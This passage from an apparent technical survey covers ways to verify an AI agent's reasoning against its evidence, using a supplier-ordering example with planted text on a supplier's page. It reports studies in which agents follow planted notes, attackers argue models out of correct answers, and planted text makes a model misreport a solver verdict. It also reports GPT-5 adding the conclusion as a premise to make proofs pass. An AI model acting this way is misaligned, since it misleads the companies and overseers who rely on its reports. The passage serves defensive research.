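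For an agent, the program starts from the proposed action and follows the links backwards. The order from A depends on step 5, which depends on steps 1 to 4. In the 20-step version, the other 15 steps might concern the delivery address or the format of the order form, and a mistake there wouldn't affect the choice of supplier. The verifier can then object if any step on the path to the action is unsupported, however low U is. The links show only how the steps in the written argument support each other.

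An agent's reasoning is harder to check than a solution to a maths problem because its premises include observations, and it is easy to leave out the page that refutes a claim. For example, "A is the cheapest eligible supplier" depends on every supplier's page, even if the agent mentions only A's. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that missing a premise does more damage than including an unnecessary one. The program should therefore include any page that might be relevant.

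Alternatively, the agent can name its evidence as it writes. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a record to each sentence of its answer. The record identifies the tool call and the passage or part of an image that the sentence relies on, and labels the sentence as a quotation, a summary or an inference. A checker verifies that the tool call exists, and that the cited evidence is genuine and supports the sentence.

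For their training data, Yu and colleagues also removed each cited piece of evidence and discarded the example if neither the answer nor its record changed. This catches citations that play no part in the reasoning, but it can also reject good ones when two observations contain the same fact. Even when every citation is genuine, an agent that has misread B's page can fail to cite it, so the verifier needs to look for contrary evidence itself.

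### Recording where each observation came from

A link from a step to an observation doesn't show whether the observation is good evidence for the step. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influences an agent's step from what supports it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

To keep the two apart, the verifier needs provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from and who could have written it. For each observation, the record should include:

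- the source, such as a web address or the name of a tool
- when the agent received the text and, if known, when someone last updated it
- who could write to the source
- whether the text may supply facts, rules or neither

A single label for a whole page is too coarse. In the supplier example, the labels might look like this:

| Text | Who could write it | What it may supply |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions | The company | Facts and rules |
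| A's page, on A's own price | Supplier A | Facts |
| A's page, on which certificates count | Supplier A | Neither |
| A's page, on B's certificate | Supplier A | Neither |
| The certificate issuer's register | The issuer | Facts |

Text labelled "neither" may still be true. A might be right that B has lost its certificate, but the agent should confirm this with the issuer before relying on it. Whether such labels stay accurate when text has been planted is a separate question.

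The evidence should include times, because a certificate can expire between the day the agent reads about it and the day it places an order. Notes that the agent saves should carry the same label as the text they came from. Otherwise, a rule planted in that text could later be mistaken for the agent's own.

The program that fetches the text should write the label and store it outside anything the agent reads, so that an attacker can't forge it the way the senders of the fake emails were forged. Developers can borrow a format from PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard for recording where data came from. Protecting the record is less well established, and Wang and colleagues found few systems with a reported way to detect later changes to it.

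### A test of whether agents check what they read

*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tests what agents do when a plausible claim conflicts with the current records. In one scenario, the agent must choose the address where a program will send finished reports. The job request and the official registry both give the current address, but a leftover note claims that this address failed its tests and that an older one works. The agent fails if it chooses the older one.

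An automated generator turned 11 such scenarios into 55 cases, five per scenario, and used the results of each round to write the next. Sheng and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and five scaffolds (the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools). They ran each case five times per combination, for a total of 3,850 runs.

Agents took the false path in 3,206 runs, or 83.3%. The rate ranged from 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. It also varied a lot by scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code never took the false path on a decision about a database migration but always took it on one about a billing ledger.

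These rates come from a stress test, and Sheng and colleagues caution against reading them as failure rates in ordinary use. Every run contained a misleading claim, so the rates can't be compared with error rates on the same tasks without one. Still, the agents mostly failed to find the right answer, although they could have found it in every case.

Checking whether the conclusion follows would not have been enough in many of these runs, because the leftover note does support the older address if the verifier accepts the note as a premise. The verifier also needs to know that the registry, not the note, determines which address is current.

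Sheng and colleagues inspected the four scaffolds whose code is public. All four enforce limits on actions, for example by asking for approval before certain commands, but none enforces a check on evidence. Only OpenClaw labels where evidence came from, and its labels are partial. A developer adding a verifier to one of these scaffolds would have to build most of the record-keeping first.

One of the successful cases shows what good labelling should achieve. A downloaded script contained a claim that a database migration should go ahead, and running it would have overwritten the agent's decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the script, worked out what it would do, and checked the records of who had authority to approve the migration. It declined to run the script in all five attempts. The script's contents were good evidence of what it would do, but they didn't show that anyone had approved the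 migration.

### Screenshots and incomplete pages

Some observations are hard to compare with a claim even when their source is clear. A claim about a screenshot might depend on a region of the image, some text within it, or a count of the objects it shows. A program has to interpret the image first and can misread it. If the verifier receives only the agent's description of the screenshot, it can't detect such a mistake. The record should therefore keep the original image, mark the relevant region, and include text that a separate program has extracted.

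Careful records do not guarantee a correct answer. After training, Yu and colleagues' model scored 94% for evidence traceability but only 78% for answer accuracy.

When pages are long, a verifier may not be able to process everything the agent has read, so a search program often selects the passages that seem relevant to each claim. For instance, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger gave the verifier the ten most relevant passages in the biography test. This works well for claims that something is present on a page, but the verifier needs the complete page to confirm a claim of absence, such as "B has no certificate". If the search misses the passage about the certificate, the false claim can look supported. The verifier should be able to answer "cannot tell", and it should accept claims of absence only if the observation is complete.

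Scaffolds may also cut off long outputs before the agent reads them. If the agent received only the first half of B's page and the certificate is in the second half, the agent can accurately report that it saw no certificate there, but it would be wrong to conclude that B has none. The record should contain both the full page and the part that reached the agent, so that the verifier can distinguish a misreading from an incomplete reading, which the agent can fix by opening the rest of the page.

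## Judging support with language models and trained classifiers

After a program pairs each claim in an agent's reasoning with the relevant evidence, a checker judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Developers can choose from three main kinds of checker.

| Checker | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | A text and one claim | A label or score for how the text bears on the claim | Pairs of texts and claims with known labels |
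| Prompted judge | Usually the task, the evidence and one or more steps | Whatever the prompt asks for, such as a score or an explanation | None for this purpose |
| Trained step verifier | The task, the history and the next step or action | A score or verdict, sometimes with reasons | Reasoning traces with a label for each step |

Case 1 of the supplier example is a useful test for all three. The agent writes that B has no certificate, although B's page shows a valid one, and concludes that A is the cheapest eligible supplier.

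### Entailment classifiers

A traditional entailment classifier labels a claim as entailed by a text, contradicted by it, or neutral, meaning neither. B's page contradicts the claim that B has no certificate. If the page did not mention certificates, the right label would be neutral. The difference is useful to an agent because a contradiction suggests that the agent misread the page, while a neutral label suggests that it should look further.

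*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small classifier that returns only "supported" or "unsupported", so it doesn't separate claims the evidence contradicts from claims it neither supports nor contradicts. The paper merges these two categories because contradictions were rare in its test data. Contradictions may be more common when someone is trying to mislead an agent, so a verifier for agents should probably keep all three labels.

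Much of MiniCheck's training data is synthetic. For one part, the developers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences together. They then had it rewrite each document without one of those sentences. The result looks much like the original but no longer supports the claim, so the classifier has to learn to check every fact. For another part, they removed single sentences from documents written by people. These methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

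The main version of the MiniCheck classifier has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. On a benchmark that combines ten sets of claims labelled by people, it was as accurate as GPT-4 at one 400th of the cost. GPT-4 is long out of date, so it is unclear how the classifier would compare with today's models, but it is probably still much cheaper. Cost matters because the number of checks grows quickly with the number of facts and documents. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

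Small classifiers tend to make mistakes when a claim combines several facts or depends on several sentences. In one example from the same paper, one speaker in an interview says that some airlines describe both weather and labour problems as out of their control. The other speaker agrees about weather but not about labour. A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines, which is wrong about the weather. A classifier that matches the summary to the general meaning of the conversation will miss this error.

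MiniCheck would have a good chance of catching the false claim in Case 1, because B's page is direct evidence against it. The conclusion that A is the cheapest eligible supplier is harder to check, because it depends on three pages and the company's instructions. MiniCheck normally compares a claim with one document at a time and accepts it if any document supports it. A developer could join the pages into one document, although the datasets in the MiniCheck paper did not require this.

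The rule that one supporting document is enough also fails in Case 3, where A's page falsely claims that B has lost its certificate. The classifier would find support on A's page and accept the claim, whatever B's page showed. A verifier that uses such a classifier should therefore look for contradictions as well as support, and exclude pages with no authority over the fact in question.

Classifiers can also check some claims about images. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts the objects, actions and times mentioned in a reasoning step, finds the matching video frames, and runs object detectors and similar programs on them. The pipeline then labels the step supported, unsupported or unverifiable. Two human annotators reviewed 120 steps, and their labels agreed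 with the automatic ones 86% of the time.

That paper also covers embodied agents, which control a robot or a simulated body. These agents make some claims about their own movements, such as having turned left, that an object detector can't check from an ordinary image. The pipeline uses depth maps and movement logs instead. Such claims appeared in 18.4% of the steps in one set of navigation tasks, so a verifier with only the images would have had to leave many steps undecided.

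### Language models as judges

A developer can also give a general language model the evidence and a reasoning step, and ask whether the evidence supports the step. This requires no training data, and the model can follow an argument across several pages and explain its verdict. However, each call costs money, and the verdict depends on how the developer words the question.

*SAFE* (2026) uses a verifier of this kind, which receives a question, the relevant passages and the reasoning so far. The verifier labels each new step as valid or with the type of error it contains. It also returns a diagnosis in plain language and guidance on how to fix the error. In Case 1, the diagnosis could be that B's page lists a certificate issued in 2024, and the guidance could be to compare B's price with A's.

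The verifier in *ACCORD* (2026) inspects a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and can gather its own evidence from the environment as long as it changes nothing there. If it rejects the action, it gives the agent the conflicting evidence but none of its own reasoning, so that the agent corrects itself using the facts rather than another model's opinion. For the purchasing agent, such a verifier could reopen B's page and return the line about the certificate. This would also help if the agent had received an incomplete copy of the page.

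Judges can miss an error because of the assumptions they are given. *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) uses three judges that each score a step from 0 to 1. One checks the step against an image, one checks its logic, and one checks that it stays on the question. All three assume that the earlier steps are correct. In Case 1, such a judge could reject the claim about B and still approve the conclusion about A, so the program that combines the verdicts has to count the first failure against the conclusion too.

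Judges have particular trouble spotting missing premises. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could spot three kinds of planted fault in a chain of reasoning: an omitted premise, a contradiction and a fabrication. Omissions were the hardest to spot for every model and for human readers. The models' results also depended on how the researchers put the question.

This finding is worrying for agents, because an attacker could get the same order placed through an omission in the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent writes that A has a valid certificate, that C has none, and that A is therefore the cheapest eligible supplier. The statements about A and C are true, but the agent has left out B. A judge that checks the steps one by one may find no fault before the conclusion, and may then fail to notice that a third supplier exists. Asking the judge directly whether the agent considered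 every supplier would probably help.

More capable agents may also make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models judge answers written by 15 models. The judges found wrong answers harder to recognise when a stronger model had written them. Weak models' wrong answers often contained superficial mistakes that made them easier to detect, such as contradictions, which were less common in strong models' answers. Corrupted reasoning may well resemble a strong model's errors, since an otherwise careful argument can contain one false claim.

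Judges are already common in research on agents. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of hallucinations in agents, uses a model judge to score agents' behaviour. It cites earlier tests in which agents invented buttons that weren't on the page or wrongly assumed that an action had succeeded. These errors resemble the misreading in Case 1. They are hard to study because the same agent may make the mistake in one run and not in the next.

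### Keeping false steps out of the premises

One way to stop an early error from spreading is to control which earlier claims the judge may use. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, You, Xue and colleagues (2025) divide unsound steps into those that misstate the given information, those that draw an invalid inference, and those that reason validly from an earlier error. They argue that a judge that reads the whole chain at once is easily distracted by the last type, because each such step agrees with the faulty one before it.

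Their method, ARES, goes through the steps in order and keeps a claim as a premise only if the claims already kept support it. When the support is uncertain, ARES keeps the claim in some samples and leaves it out of others. The score for step *k* is an average over *N* samples:

τₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ E(Pᵢ, cₖ)

Here cₖ is the claim in step *k*, Pᵢ is the set of premises kept in sample *i*, and E is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that those premises entail the claim. The entailment model can be a general language model.

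In Case 1, suppose the entailment model gives the false claim about B a probability of 0.05. ARES then keeps it as a premise in about 5% of samples. Suppose also that the conclusion about A scores 0.95 when the false claim is among the premises and 0.05 when it isn't. The overall score for the conclusion is

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

A judge that assumed the earlier steps were correct would have given it 0.95.

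The method comes with a guarantee about the number of samples. For a chain of *m* steps, every score will be within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For the five steps of Case 1, 231 samples are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 90% probability. Each sample may need one check per step, though a program can reuse results when the same premises come up again. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the entailment model misreads B's page, taking more samples won't correct the mistake.

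You et al. compared ARES with simpler ways of using the same two models. This table gives the results on PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps with labelled errors. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

| What the model uses to judge a step | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Only claims kept as sound (ARES) | 0.640 | 0.636 |
| All earlier claims | 0.596 | 0.641 |
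| Only the information given at the start | 0.484 | 0.530 |
| The whole chain at once | 0.643 | 0.675 |

A single reading of the whole chain did as well as ARES or better here, and took much less compute. On a second benchmark, DeltaBench, ARES did better than the other step-by-step method with GPT-4o-mini but slightly worse with Qwen3-4B. Its clearest advantage was on very long synthetic chains in which an early error spreads, where it scored 90.3%, 27.6 percentage points ahead of the alternatives. This result is encouraging because agents often produce long traces, and a misread page can affect everything that follows. For a short trace like the one in Case 1, though, a plain judge may be enough.

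ARES either assumes that the information given at the start is correct or uses a probability that someone else supplies. An agent's developer would have to estimate how likely each page is to be right, and ARES provides no method for doing so.

### Verifiers trained on labelled steps

The best-known trained verifiers are process reward models, which are language models with an added component that classifies each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. They are trained on solutions with every step labelled. Other trained verifiers generate an explanation before giving a verdict, which takes longer but lets a person see why a step failed.

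Labelled examples of agents' mistakes are scarce because datasets of agent behaviour usually record only successful runs. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the mistakes for VeGAS, their system for embodied agents that do household tasks in simulated homes. They had OpenAI's o3 rewrite about 4,500 successful runs from one environment and 6,500 from another, turning each into a failed run with a plausible error, such as picking up the wrong object or trying to put something in a cabinet without opening it first. The same model then explained whether each action was correct.

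At each step, VeGAS samples up to 16 candidate actions from the agent, each with its reasoning. The verifier scores every candidate five times, and the agent carries out the one with the highest average score. With 16 candidates this takes 96 model calls, but most of them can run in parallel, so each step takes 8 seconds instead of 3.

Singhi and colleagues also tried the verifier without training. This table gives the share of tasks completed. In each row, the agent and the verifier used the same base model.

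| Agent and benchmark | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B on LangR | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B on EB-ALFRED | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B on EB-ALFRED | 48% | 48% | 51% |

The untrained verifier made no real difference, even though the candidates usually included a good action. On LangR, o3 judged at least one of ten candidates correct 89% of the time, but the verifier could not identify it until it was trained on examples of mistakes. These models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so a much stronger model might do better without training. Still, the result is a good reason to test a prompted judge before relying on it.

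The trained verifier also helped agents it had not been trained with. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model more than 20 times its size, from 30% to 38%. A company could therefore train one small verifier and use it with a larger, rented model.

But VeGAS does not check whether the agent's observations support its reasoning. According to the supplement to *Think Twice, Act Once*, the prompt for labelling the training data counts an action as correct if it advances the task, even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In one example, the agent should move a cleanser but plans to move a bowl. It goes to the kitchen counter, and this step is labelled "correct" because the cleanser might be there too. Only picking up the bowl counts as a mistake. A purchasing verifier trained this way could approve every step leading up to the wrong order.

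Singhi and colleagues also trained a version of the verifier that receives no images. It matched the original on LangR, at 71%, and was only slightly worse on EB-ALFRED, at 47.5% against 49%. They suggest that this works because the agent's reasoning already describes the scene. The description can stand in for the images when it is accurate, but in Case 1 it is wrong.

To train a verifier for Case 1, a developer would need labels for the claims themselves. They could take clean traces, change one statement so that it no longer matches the page, and label that statement unsupported whatever the agent does next. In some examples, the agent's action should stay the same, so that the verifier doesn't learn to pass every step that leads to a sensible action. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* makes a similar point about question answering, where a model can reach the right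 answer through incorrect reasoning.

### Auditing and repairing the reasoning

SAVeR, the system in *Verify Before You Commit*, goes beyond flagging unsupported steps and tries to repair them before the agent acts. It works in four stages:

1. The agent answers the same question in four styles, for example by stating its assumptions first or by starting from the evidence.
2. The system picks two of the four answers for auditing. It favours answers of good quality whose reasoning differs in structure, so that the audit doesn't examine the same mistake twice.
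3. An auditor looks for missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisations. For each fault it reports the step, the type and a test that a repaired version must pass.
4. The system changes as little of the reasoning as it can to pass those tests, and then audits the result again. It repeats this up to ten times before choosing between the repaired answers.

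The second audit matters because fixing one fault can expose another. In Case 1, the auditor could flag the claim about B as a contradiction and require the agent to quote a line from B's page. Once the agent corrected the claim, the conclusion that A is the cheapest eligible supplier would no longer follow, and the second audit should flag that conclusion.

In a real example from the paper, the agent had to find the seating capacity of an arena. One answer gave an estimate of 3,700, based on a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The auditor flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the repaired answer used the exact figure from a source.

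The main results come from small open models answering questions that require several documents. This table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, one of the question sets. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

| Method | Unsupported steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several copies of the model | 23.9% | 43.1% |
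| SAVeR without the audit | 26.7% | 43.8% |
| SAVeR without the repair stage | 37.6% | 44.0% |
| Full SAVeR | 9.1% | 43.7% |

SAVeR removed most of the unsupported steps, and the share of traces with no detected fault rose from 25% with plain chain of thought to 81%. Compared with the version that skips repair, the full system had about a quarter as many unsupported steps but slightly lower accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy over plain chain of thought seems to come from producing several answers and choosing between them.

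There are two plausible explanations. Most of the unsupported steps may have had no effect on the answer, so repairing them couldn't improve it. Or the repairs may have changed the wording enough to pass the audit without correcting the underlying mistake. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for a security check because a repair that makes a bad order look well supported is worse than no repair.

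The measurement also favours SAVeR because the same audit protocol guides the repairs and scores the final reasoning, so the system is partly optimising for its own test. An independent check by people or a different model would be more convincing. *Verify Before You Commit* acknowledges that the auditor relies on the agent's underlying model, whose biases may affect the verdicts. None of the experiments included an attacker, so they provide no direct evidence about planted text, and the case for SAVeR as a defence rests for now on its design.

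### Testing every candidate against the evidence

Another approach is to examine the evidence on every option, including those the agent rejected. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) have a model draw up a matrix with a row for each possible answer and a column for each piece of evidence. In each cell, the model records whether the evidence supports the answer, opposes it or is irrelevant. The model keeps an answer if more evidence supports it than opposes it and it meets a key requirement. The model may draw a conclusion only after ruling out at least half of the answers, and it then chooses the remaining answer with the most support.

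Their original purpose was diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine, but the supplier example fits the format too. With all three pages read correctly, the matrix might look like this, with a valid certificate as the key requirement:

| Supplier | Within budget | Valid certificate | Lowest price with a certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supports | Supports | Opposes | Survives |
| B | Supports | Supports | Supports | Survives |
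| C | Supports | Opposes | Irrelevant | Ruled out |

With the correct reading, B has the most support, but the matrix rules out only one of the three suppliers, so the protocol would have the model re-examine the evidence. In Case 1, the agent's misreading changes B's certificate cell to "opposes". The matrix then rules out both B and C, which meets the requirement, so the protocol accepts A. The rule is meant to make the model more careful, but here it would lead the model to recheck the correct reading and accept the false one. The rule suits diagnosis, where most candidates should be ruled out, better than a choice between several acceptable suppliers.

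The cells are more useful than the stopping rule. When the model marks a cell as opposing, it should name the evidence. An agent that ruled out B for lacking a certificate would have to cite where B's page shows this, and a verifier could easily check that the page doesn't. The matrix also makes omissions visible, since skipping B leaves a row empty.

Liu, Qi and colleagues tested an adapted version on 243 maths word problems whose premises included equations altered to be false, running each problem three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model first checked every equation against the numbers and relations in the problem and against the other equations, rewriting any that were inconsistent. It then solved the problem from the corrected equations.

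The first stage flagged 89.8% of the false equations and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the true ones. The false alarm rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 12.4%) because only 133 of the 2,298 equations were true. The 89.8% figure excludes runs in which a program couldn't read the model's verdicts. If those count as misses, it falls to 79.2%.

The protocol fully restored accuracy, though the false premises hadn't lowered it much. On problems that the model could solve with true premises, it scored 98.6% with those premises, 94.7% with the false ones and 99.6% with the protocol. Telling the model to correct any errors gave about 96%. This is good evidence that explicitly checking the premises works better than a general warning. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the test used one fairly robust model and falsehoods that it could detect from the problem itself.

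Models also resist a fixed falsehood more easily than an attacker who responds to them. Liu, Qi and colleagues cite a technical report in which an attacker could read a model's reasoning and argue against it turn by turn. For one small, widely used model, the rate of harmful changes of answer rose from 12.2% to 98.9% when its only defence was to explain its reasoning. A verifier that showed the model the source evidence again prevented all of these changes, while one that only asserted the right answer let through up to 54.4%.

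The protocol can make ordinary performance worse. On the diagnosis benchmark, which is scored from 0 to 1, it lowered Qwen3-32B's scores by 0.087 and 0.112 on the two tasks. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores by about 0.27, but only because the model often failed to finish its answer without the protocol. In tests on the smaller Qwen3-4B, adding the matrix to the rest of the protocol made no significant difference to the score. A developer would want the protocol mainly for the record it leaves and for catching false premises.

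### When the verifier shares the agent's errors

A verifier is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent misreads one page in 100, and the verifier misses 10% of those misreadings. One false claim gets through in every 1,000 pages. If the verifier tends to misread the same pages as the agent and misses half of the misreadings, five get through. The verifier's average accuracy across all pages could be the same in both cases.

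*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this directly with questions about medical images. The researchers collected wrong answers from six models on five datasets, then had each model judge all of them without being told which model had written each one. After controlling for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, they found that judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. Each judgement was made in a fresh context, so the effect doesn't depend on the judge having access to its earlier reasoning.

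Different models can also share errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. Using a verifier from another company should therefore help, but it doesn't make the verifier independent, and the benefit may shrink as models improve.

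Using a different model as the verifier can still help a lot. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats whenever it is asked the same question. Asking the model again won't reveal these errors, since its answers agree. But when Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. To detect these errors better, the paper trains a small classifier on a second model's internal states as it reads the first model's answer, and combines the result with a classifier trained on the first model's own states. This method needs access to both models' internals, but a developer can get much of the benefit by choosing a verifier from a different model family.

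A verifier from the same family can still be useful. VeGAS used the same base model for the agent and the verifier, and training on mistakes was enough to make the verifier helpful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also caught most of the false equations when it had to check them before solving the problem. Neither study directly compared same-family verifiers with a different model, so the results don't show how much better a different model would have done.

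The cause of the error probably matters too. In Case 1, the agent may have missed the certificate because B's page has an odd layout. A verifier built on the same model would then be likely to miss it again, and a different model would have a better chance of finding it. But if planted text on A's page misled the agent, even the same model might judge the claim about the certificate correctly when given only that claim and B's page, because it wouldn't see the planted text.

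## Checking with logic solvers and records of what happened

A language model acting as verifier can misjudge an inference even when it has the right evidence. In two other kinds of check, an ordinary program makes the final decision. One uses a logic solver to test whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The other checks the agent's claims about its actions against a protected log. Both give more definite answers than a model judge, but they can only answer narrower questions.

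### How a solver tests a claim

A language model first translates the premises and the claim from prose into formulas that a solver can process. Many systems write these in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for logic and arithmetic, and pass them to a solver such as Z3. The solver then searches for a situation in which all the formulas are true.

To test whether the premises entail the claim, the program gives the solver the premises and the *negation* of the claim. If these can't all be true together, the claim must be true whenever the premises are, so the premises entail it. A second test checks whether the premises and the claim itself can all be true together.

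| Premises with the negated claim | Premises with the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | Entailed |
| Possible | Impossible | Contradicted |
| Possible | Possible | Undetermined |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |

The company's instructions in the supplier example become two rules, in which s and t stand for any of the three suppliers:

eligible(s) ↔ cert(s) ∧ price(s) ≤ budget

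best(s) ↔ eligible(s) ∧ ∀t (eligible(t) → price(s) ≤ price(t))

In words, a supplier is eligible exactly when it has a valid certificate and its price is within the budget. It is the best choice exactly when it is eligible and no eligible supplier is cheaper. The budget and the suppliers' pages provide the facts, where ¬ means "not":

- budget = 5000
- price(A) = 4800, cert(A)
- price(B) = 4100, cert(B)
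- price(C) = 3900, ¬cert(C)

Suppose the agent concludes best(A). B is eligible, so best(A) would require 4800 ≤ 4100, and the solver reports a contradiction. To test best(B), the solver checks whether it could be false while the premises hold. That would require an eligible supplier cheaper than B, but only C is cheaper and C has no certificate. The premises therefore entail best(B).

If B's page didn't mention certificates, cert(B) would be missing from the facts. The solver could then make best(A) true or false by changing the value of cert(B), so the verdict would be undetermined.

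If the formulas are correct, the solver catches Case 1 because "B has no certificate" contradicts cert(B). It catches Case 4, in which the agent concludes in favour of B but orders from A, only if the program also translates the proposed order into a formula and requires the order to go to the best supplier. In Case 3, according to A's page, B has lost its certificate. If the program admits both pages as premises, the solver can detect the conflict but not determine which page is right. In Case 2, someone has to decide before the solver runs whether to include A's rule about old certificates as a premise.

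### Tests on written reasoning

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply this method to each step of a model's chain of thought. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, reusing the names from earlier steps where it can.
2. Z3 checks whether the formulas accepted so far contradict or entail the new one.
3. If they do neither, a language model looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common sense. The system adds those that are consistent with what it has already accepted, and tests the step again.
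4. If the step fails, the system labels it contradictory, ungrounded or untranslatable.

For example, a question gives Charlie's birth year as 2005, and the model writes that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone. The system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes the check. The system records this premise, so a person or a second model can judge whether to accept it.

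The third stage searches for premises that would make a step succeed, which is risky for an agent that reads untrusted pages. The planted rule on A's page in Case 2 is one such premise. A developer would need to restrict the search to sources with the authority to set rules.

Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on 400 artificial logic puzzles (ProofWriter), 340 biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 367 questions about US tax law (SARA).

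| Question set | Chains that passed | Right answers among chains that passed | Right answers among all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

The middle figure, which the paper calls precision, measures whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning is valid. The figures imply that on ProofWriter, about 56% of the chains with right answers passed, compared with 11% of those with wrong answers. On SARA, the rates were about 17% and 10%, and on BioASQ about 26% and 21%. A pass is therefore good evidence of a right answer in a logic puzzle but weak evidence in a biomedical question.

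Blocking every chain that failed would also block most chains with right answers on BioASQ and SARA. Some of these blocks would be justified, because a chain can reach the right answer despite a bad step. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the model correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but in its reasoning it claimed without evidence that no other animal in the puzzle eats another.

When the model could revise its failed chains, the pass rates rose to 60%, 33% and 25%, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Some revisions may only make the reasoning easier to translate. One tax answer failed because it mentioned that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which the system couldn't express as a formula. The answer passed after the model deleted the remark. The remark was unnecessary there, but a verifier that penalises doubt could lead an agent to leave out doubts that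 matter.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that checks each step before the model writes the next one. When a step fails, the system returns the solver's findings to the model, which tries again. Across eight question sets, an average of 19% to 55% of steps remained unverified, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 63% without the system. If two attempts to replace a step fail, LogicTrack accepts the highest-scoring candidate and moves on, whereas a security check would have to stop there. Neither system's tests included an attacker or agents that use tools.

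### Errors in the translation

The solver's proof applies to the formulas and doesn't show that they match the prose they were translated from. If the translator writes ≥ instead of ≤ in the rule for best(s), "cheapest" becomes "most expensive", and the solver correctly proves from this wrong rule that the agent should order from A.

Some translation errors don't change the verdict straight away. If the translator leaves out the budget, the solver still chooses B, because all three prices are within it. The mistake matters only when every certified supplier charges more than 5,000 euros, because the formulas then allow an order that the company has forbidden.

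In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study translations that produce the expected verdict but differ in meaning from a reference translation. They count two translations as equivalent only if each entails the other. Their main benchmark has 950 translations written by language models, of which 260 gave the right verdict with the wrong meaning. That proportion reflects how they built the benchmark, so it isn't an estimate of how often such errors occur.

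They measured how well different checks separate good translations from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The solver's verdict scores 0.5 by construction, since it is the same for both. On a smaller set, translating the formulas back into prose and comparing the result with the original scored only 0.578. A language model they trained to compare the problem with its formulas reached 0.961 on the main benchmark. This is a strong result, but the reliability of the whole check again depends on a model's judgement.

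A model that controls the premises can also make a proof succeed by changing them. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to solve in Lean, a language whose software checks formal proofs. When the models wrote the formulas and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no sign that they systematically changed premises to make proofs succeed. In a second set-up, the models first fixed the formulas and then had to prove the conclusion from them. Over three runs of the 303 problems, GPT-5 added premises in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, it added the conclusion as a premise.

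A program can catch added premises by comparing the formulas before and after the proof, but this comparison can't catch a premise that was wrong from the start, which was DeepSeek-R1's more typical mistake. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model judge that checked the translation missed the change.

It would be safer for a developer to write the company's two rules by hand and let the translator fill in only the prices and certificates, which removes many opportunities for error. But the translator still has to read the suppliers' pages, so it could miss B's certificate, as the agent did in Case 1, or be misled by text planted on A's page.

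An attacker can also interfere after the solver has finished its proof. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) found that planted text can lead a model to report the opposite of the solver's conclusion, sometimes while still quoting the correct verdict. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should therefore pass the verdict to whatever decides on the action.

### Suitable tasks and the cost of checking

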